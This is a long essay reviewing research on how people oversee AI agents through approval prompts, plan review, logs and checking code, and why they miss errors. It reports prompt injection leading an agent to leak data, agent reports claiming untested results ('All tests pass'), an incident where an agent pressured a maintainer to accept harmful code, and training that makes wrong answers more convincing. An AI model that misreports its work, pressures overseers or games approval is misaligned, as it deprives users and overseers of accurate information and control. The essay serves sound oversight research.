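An approval prompt shows a person one action, often with too little information to judge it. The person could instead review the agent's plan, a log of its steps or its finished work. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more.

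### What a rejected plan shows

Users may well read plans more carefully, because a plan usually arrives once in a task instead of dozens of times and mostly concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. One described asking an agent why it wanted two classes (units of code) and why it had arranged the folders that way. Others kept refining a plan until it followed their company's coding practices or contained enough detail. If Anthropic counts telling the agent to keep planning as a rejection, many of the 39% may just be users continuing to discuss the plan. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful, so the 39% doesn't show how often users catch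 a dangerous one.

Plan review can reduce harm even if nobody catches a dangerous plan. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight strategies to supervise agents on live websites. The agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy involved a plan, but people didn't improve as much at stopping those that still appeared.

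Planning seems to reduce the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate) more than it increases the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch (the catch rate). Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 20% of them, so 16 get through. If planning halves the number of harmful actions and the reviewer still catches 20%, only 8 get through. Without planning, the reviewer would have to catch 60% to get the same result. But planning also makes harmful actions rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare dangers.

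Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), agents abandoned an average of 28% of their stated steps across 2,646 recorded coding sessions. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so straying isn't in itself a sign of bad work. But someone who approves a plan hasn't reviewed what the agent does instead. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed still treated a good plan as evidence of good work. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between.

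### Harm that no single step reveals

Someone who reads every approval prompt carefully can still approve a harmful sequence of actions. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier.

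Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens to find out what a reviewer needs to see. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, or 960 in all, about tasks such as handling email, sharing documents and buying supplies. The plainest screen showed only a short description of the action. The 20 volunteers who used it are the ones in the earlier comparison of catch rates. The next screen added the exact inputs, such as the file and recipient. Another also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

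The last screen contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction and showed the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d' | Median time per decision |
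|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Volunteers with the fuller screens also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement came from being more willing to refuse. If the people who saw the stated consequence had refused only 8.3% of harmless requests, like those with the short description, then with a d' of 1.8 they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe requests instead of 76%. That is still well above the 45% caught with the short description, so most of the gain seems to reflect better judgement.

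Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing people the evidence at all. The benefit of connecting it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with showing the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence did not visibly help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

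Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, far more than is plausible in real work. If harmful requests were rare, people would probably become more reluctant to refuse. If they refused only 1% of harmless requests but could still tell harmful from harmless as well as they did in the experiment, they would catch about 14% of harmful requests with the short description, 24% with the log and 29% with the stated consequence. The 14% is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. Showing the consequence would double the catch rate of the short description, but reviewers would still approve most harmful requests.

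Compared with the short description, the log added about 22 seconds to the median decision, or 37 cents if the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and raised the catch rate by 22.5 percentage points. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the log is worth the extra time only when approving a harmful request would cost more than about $1,650. The threshold for showing the stated consequence is about $900. Both thresholds would be higher if the catch rate improved less when harmful requests are rare. It therefore makes sense to save the fuller screens for actions that could do serious damage.

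A stated consequence also has to be correct. The experiment assumed it was, but in real use, software would have to trace where each file came from and write the statement. When Hossain and colleagues tested such software separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. They warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and they call for an experiment to test whether reviewers would notice the error.

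### Finding the right line in a long log

Much of what an agent does has no bearing on whether its result is right. *HANSEL* (2026) examines 96 logs of agents doing web tasks. The agents took about 12 steps on average, but only about three contained evidence for the answer. Coding logs can be much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of 59 actions per session, while the longest tasks in the four-screen experiment had 12 steps.

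Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners and found that several skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention. One felt that following it too closely would turn them from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Better displays could make logs easier to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three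 people noticed.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers were correct: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The questions were different for each summary, so some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty.

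Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and it may well have been. An agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and compare the right totals, yet still use a wrong number. Reviewers can easily miss that number in a flowchart because the sensible sequence of steps is easier to see.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and added highlights and links between them. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

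The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Those who did catch an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. With so few people, the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain, but there is no sign that the extra confidence was justified.

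By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy best when the screen stated the consequence. This may be because Hossain and colleagues based each statement on a record of what the agent had done, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A display that helps people find a claim may help little unless it also helps them check whether the claim is true.

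### Checking finished code

A programmer who reviews finished code can test it directly, without relying on what the agent says about it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people do this. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden defect that passed the checks in the other two. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read, run and edit the code, test it with their own examples, and question the agent.

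They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a weak safeguard.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these programmers did at least one check beyond the required one, but they often chose the wrong check. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not.

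In 23 cases, the programmers did only general checks that weren't aimed at any particular risk. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. Some students in the Berlin experiments had also opened the right readings without taking them in. In four more cases, the programmers recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

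Programmers who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups. An employer who judged reviewers by visible activity could mistake careful reading for idleness.

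Participants with more Python skill fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check the agents' work, which requires knowing what could be wrong with the code.

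That is a problem when people use agents for work they couldn't do themselves. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted agents more in areas they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, though two agents can make the same mistake.

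The developers also tended to treat passing tests as proof that code was correct, an assumption that makes the hidden defects easy to miss. Several acknowledged that relying on tests works only if the tests are good. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the developers in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company, so these habits may not be typical of developers now.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after the agent visibly failed. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after they had completed a task with correct code. One success may have been enough to make them relax again. If so, the failure made them careful for a much shorter time than it did in Berlin, where students who had seen an early failure continued to check more.

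The evidence for such a rapid change is weak, because only six people had a correct task in between. Programmers also fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Overall, though, the programmers fixed about the same share of hidden defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as of those that came before one (39%).

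Learning about their own mistakes may have helped more. After the first three tasks, programmers saw how their solutions had done in fuller tests. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but when they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it more often, in 19 of 20 cases in the second half compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

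Practice may explain some of this improvement. Learning their results may also have made participants unusually suspicious, since one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". Programmers at work have less reason to expect traps, and they may never find out what they missed.

### Watching the agent work

Reviewing finished work comes too late to stop an email or a payment. People can instead watch the agent while it works, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did, and when they did, they usually only glanced at its activity. One likely reason is that they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

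People watched more closely in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study's websites contained 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that manipulate users, such as trick questions and pre-ticked boxes. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause the recording or skip ahead to show that they disagreed with an action.

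Participants avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They did equally well on four and worse on two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which 80% avoided while supervising and 33% alone. Participants avoided forced account registration less often while supervising (25%) than alone (40%). Each rate appears to come from only about ten people, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

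The participants did better partly because they were cautious. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This could protect them from a manipulation they hadn't noticed. They reported noticing manipulations less often when supervising, answering "no" 66% of the time when asked if they had seen any, compared with 59% when working alone. They seem to have become more willing to refuse without getting better at recognising the danger. Skipping ahead in a recording has no consequences, but stopping a real agent at every surprise would also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

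Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. When the agent shopped, several participants looked only at the product it had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and realised they might be too small. Thirteen participants said they had to work out for themselves why the agent made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

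Participants were more careful when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, and almost always examined the action before approving it. They seem to have checked much more carefully than people do with coding prompts, perhaps because Operator asks less often and at moments that are obviously important. Chen and colleagues also found that having the controls to intervene wasn't enough, because people had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

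## How do users of language models differ from pilots and plant operators?

In most of the simulator experiments, participants had accurate readings that didn't depend on the automation, so anyone who looked could find the error. People who review an AI agent's work often have no comparable source to check it against. The agent's failures are also harder to foresee, it can produce fluent arguments for its proposals, and its developers may have trained it on human approval. Its users seldom have an operator's training. These differences suggest that users will catch even fewer errors than the older experiments predict. But users can usually stop and check in ways a pilot can't, which could help them catch more.

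### When the agent writes the evidence

A coding agent usually ends its work with a report of what it did, and many developers read this report instead of the log. In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the reports with the logs in 5,115 sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

Many of the actions missing from reports were presumably routine, and a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. But reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is not a useful sign of trouble. About 0.3% of all actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder. If agents reported these no more often than other actions, readers would learn of only one in eleven, though agents may well report them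 more often.

When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log. The further it had strayed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan (correlation 0.55). This finding concerns the types of step and their order, and doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone or that its results were wrong. Still, a reviewer who checks the report against the plan may find that they agree in exactly the sessions where the log differs from both.

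Some reports also included results that nothing in the log supported. One read "All tests pass", though the agent had searched the test files but never run the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They drew these from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the unsupported share of all claims is probably lower.

The older experiments therefore probably overstate how much careful reading helps when reviewers have only the agent's own account. They are a better guide when reviewers open the log or the diff.

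Even independent evidence helps only if people give it enough weight. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined slides of lung tissue alongside an AI's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, and in 12 cases a pathologist became less accurate by adopting an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, and for each they saw both the image and a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among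 inexperienced ones.

### Failures nobody can list

The life-support system in the Berlin experiments had nine possible faults, and the researchers knew which readings would confirm each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no one can list all of an agent's possible action sequences or failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. This makes it hard to define a sufficient check, or to train reviewers on examples that resemble the failures they will eventually meet. Reviewers will probably catch unfamiliar failures least often.

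An agent's reliability also changes from task to task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading AI systems "jagged" because a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that seems simpler. In the flight simulations, people caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied than when it was constant. But variation can keep people alert only if they notice some of the failures, and an agent's user may never learn that something went wrong.

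Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that matters. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the model was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it argued against the student's answer.

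Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95% of them if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Students trusted the model from the start and trusted it less only when they found out it had been wrong.

Agents' users get some feedback, because code crashes and tests fail, but a leaked password may produce no visible sign. So the benefit of variable reliability may extend only to failures that users soon discover.

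Users also have to deal with model changes. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied involved 15 model versions. A user who has seen 3,000 harmless commands can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is harmful. But if the developer replaced the model 500 commands ago, the user can only be that confident that fewer than about 6 in 1,000 of the new model's commands are harmful. The new model may be better, but the user may trust it as much as the old one even if it isn't. CSET cites a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to systems that could be less capable.

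### Advice in fluent language

The aid in Skitka's simulator told students which button to press, but a language model can also argue for its answer. Jones and colleagues measured the difference this makes in another experiment with 420 students. They picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had an AI assistant recommend the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw a single line stating the answer. Of the students who had the conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line.

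| Feedback on earlier questions | Assistant's earlier advice | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Jones and colleagues instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to make things up, so ordinary advice may persuade fewer people. A conversation contains arguments as well as pleasant wording, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Flattery was the strategy most associated with success, which is some evidence that an agreeable tone matters. A typical approval prompt is more like the single line, but an agent that explains its plan or answers questions about a command is more like the conversation.

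Doctors are vulnerable too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

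Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of this gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question before seeing the AI's answer, so the researchers could count both the answers the AI improved and those it made worse. The AI cited sources, and the physicians judged whether these supported its answer. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

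When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already leaning towards the AI's answer may have been readier to see support for it.

People often judge an answer by how it sounds. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which several participants found a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In one, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice a contradiction. The result from Chanda and colleagues suggests that even a source can mislead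 people if it only appears to support the answer.

Fluent language therefore probably makes people more willing to approve requests without making them better at recognising bad ones. Automation bias also occurs without fluent language, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had seen only a rating. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse, though the comparison by Jones and colleagues comes close to doing so.

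### Training on approval

Unlike a cockpit instrument, a language model can get better at winning people's approval, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. When raters don't notice that an answer is wrong, training rewards it.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of which people would recognise as wrong. Training removes 45 of those 60, but only 10 of the 40 that people wouldn't recognise. The model now gives 45 wrong answers, and the share that people would recognise has fallen from 60% to about 33%. Training has improved the model but unintentionally made it harder to check.

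*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence of this. It compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and found that this training could make wrong answers more convincing. On programming tasks, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, but some of its programs were still wrong. Models and training methods have changed a lot since, so the size of the effect measured then is weak evidence about current agents.

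More recent work gives reasons to expect the problem to continue. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that some models validate users more often than other people would, and that users prefer and trust these models more. They also warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of a model's training. Lumbroso argues that an agent which learns what its supervisor accepts has learned about the supervisor instead of the task. Neither measured whether this happens with approval prompts.

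People are also poor at telling whether bad advice is a mistake or deliberate. Jones and colleagues told a model to argue for wrong answers. Students who knew the model had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent submitted harmful code to a real software project and tried to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI cautioned that it had seen few such events, under unusual conditions, and couldn't yet say how likely they were elsewhere. In October, it published a follow-up on why the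 agent had done this.

An agent's faults, unlike those in a simulator, may depend on what the person checking for them tends to overlook. If they do, a reviewer who catches most ordinary mistakes may still miss most of the ones that get past training. Good test results are also weaker evidence for an agent than for a gauge, because Bengio and colleagues report that models can tell tests from real use more often than before.

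### Users are not trained operators

Pilots go through selection, training and regular assessment, while almost anyone can start using an AI agent. CSET describes a similar gap among car drivers, who may get new driver-assistance features through a software update that comes with written notes but no exam. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

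Untrained users will probably catch fewer errors than trained operators do, but training only partly helps. Airline pilots still followed false warnings, and the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after a course on evaluating AI. Knowing the subject may help more than knowing about AI. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Programmers with more Python skill fixed more hidden defects, while experience with agents made no detectable difference.

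Pilots also have more to lose than users of language models. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people are more careful when they have something at stake. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some could consult an AI whose answers were nearly always wrong, and everyone could decline to answer.

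In one experiment, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without the AI and 10% with it. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, those figures rose to 33% and 17%. People with money at stake asked for the AI's advice slightly less often, but access to the AI still lowered accuracy more than the money raised it. Incentives may have a larger effect when someone's job is at risk, though telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.

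A control-room operator's main job is to notice problems, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Every refusal delays the user's own task, which should make users more reluctant to refuse, even if they recognise danger as well as an operator would. But users set the goal, so they are better placed to notice when the agent does more than they asked.

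The maintainer who refused the harmful code in AISI's incident had no stake in the agent finishing its task. One case can't show that this was why the maintainer refused, but experimenters could test the idea by asking people to review requests from someone else's agent.

### Time to stop and check

Skitka's students had to respond while flying, but an approval prompt stays open until the user answers it. Before answering, users can stop other work, question the agent, run a test or try the command on a copy of the project. Users who do this are much like the simulator participants who did well because monitoring was their only task.

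Users can also undo many mistakes, which a pilot usually can't. Version control lets them repair many mistakes afterwards, so less depends on each approval. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that hard-to-reverse commands, such as forced overwrites and deletions, came up about once in every five sessions. Users also can't recall a leaked key or an email sent to the wrong person.

People don't always use the chance to stop. In one of the film experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI, but only 3% when they could consult it. The effect was just as strong in another experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as an agent's proposal does. There, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Declining to answer is a bit like pausing before approving a command, because both require the person to recognise that they don't know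 enough yet.

Questioning the agent is also a less independent check than running a test, because the same model produces both the proposal and the answer. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could question the assistant too, and the conversation misled more of them than the single line did. A question is most useful when the answer names something the user can check, such as a file or a test result.

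Physicians seem to do better when they can gather their own evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, where physicians could question and examine their patients. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians with the chatbot weren't simply copying its assessments, although it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

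### People also reject good advice

Users of language models may rely on them too little as well as too much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have discounted its good advice, or not known how to use it well.

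Later trials are more favourable to combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a trial published that year found physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study adopted the AI's correct advice in only 64% of the cases where they had been wrong. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It is strongest among highly trained experts.

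People can rely on an AI too much and too little in the same session. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. Counting rejected wrong advice as a catch and rejected correct advice as a false refusal gives a d' of about 0.3, which means they could barely tell correct advice from wrong. More elaborate displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they recognised errors. Making participants more suspicious would have led them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

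These results suggest we can't safely predict that all users will over-rely on language models. Experts who already have an answer may tend to keep it, like the Fort Sill students who chose their own answers over the computer's. But users who approve an agent's command usually haven't worked out an alternative. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, since they often have their own views about plans.

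### Would limited attention produce the same result anyway?

These differences arguably matter little. Parasuraman and Manzey treat attention as central to complacency and automation bias, and people have the same limited attention whatever machine they supervise. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) applies their account to language models, but adds that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible.

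Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports this argument. Testers approved most of the commands, even though no agent argued for them or adapted to what testers overlooked. An expert on cockpit automation could have predicted a poor result without knowing anything about language models.

But inattention can't explain every failure. The students in Jones and colleagues' study had one question in front of them and no other task, and the assistant still persuaded 42% of them to abandon the answer they had been surest of. Many of the programmers who missed hidden defects had done extra checks. In the flight simulators, by contrast, people caught nearly all the failures once they had nothing else to do. Reducing distractions should therefore help reviewers notice an obviously dangerous command, but it will help less when a wrong claim looks right to someone paying full attention.

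## When is empty approval the fault of those who designed the job?

Someone who pays full attention may still be unable to check an agent's requests, because other people decided how many would arrive, how long each could take and what the screen would show. Parasuraman and Riley called this abuse. With AI agents, the people responsible are the product's designers, who decide when the agent asks for approval, and managers, who decide who answers and what else that person has to do.

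Organisations can make opposite choices about how much to trust similar machines. CSET compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army's procedures favoured the machine's output, while the Navy's favoured the crew's judgement. CSET traces the difference to training, doctrine and certification, and finds that a bias towards either the machine or the crew can cause harm.

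### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how well-meaning engineers create bad jobs in industrial plants. They consider the operator unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the engineers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a record of someone pressing "Yes" several hundred times doesn't show that they noticed what they were approving.

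The operator also has to judge a computer that the company installed because it does the job better. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Engineers could make the computer work at a speed and by methods that the operator can follow, but they would lose some of the efficiency they wanted. A company that slowed its AI agents until a person could follow every step would also lose efficiency.

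Operators also lose skill when they only watch. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. After a year of only watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall without use. But when the automation fails, something unusual is usually happening, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never gain that knowledge. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

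In a tribute with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) argues that later accidents show these problems are still unsolved. He also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand were better at noticing its failures than people who watched automation control it.

The irony that operators lose the manual skills they need to take over applies only weakly to approval prompts. A programmer who refuses a command usually leaves the project as it was, whereas a pilot can't stop the aircraft in mid-air. Bainbridge thought that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Approvers therefore seldom need quick, practised movements, but they do need to recognise a bad command. That takes the kind of knowledge Bainbridge thought people acquire only by doing the work and seeing the results. A programmer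 who hasn't written a database command for a year may be slower to notice that the agent's is wrong.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, their users practise less, think less critically about the results and lose track of what is going on. This leaves them least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. Mitchell and colleagues blame current products for making this worse, because developers tell users to check the agent's work but give them almost nothing to check it with.

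The evidence behind this is a mix of decades of research on automation, studies of people who rely on generative AI, interviews with developers who felt distant from the code they had to review, and developers' complaints about the tedium of supervising agents. One study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that difference in brain activity doesn't by itself show that anyone lost a skill.

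Most of this research concerns people who use AI to do a task. Mitchell and colleagues infer that months of reviewing an agent's actions would have a similar effect on the ability to review them. That's plausible, but they cite no study that measured what share of problems the same reviewers caught before and after months of this work.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured a loss of skill among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some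 of the fall.

For programmers, the best evidence is about skills they never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who hadn't averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. One short session can't show what happens over a career, but the result resembles what Bainbridge feared for later generations of operators.

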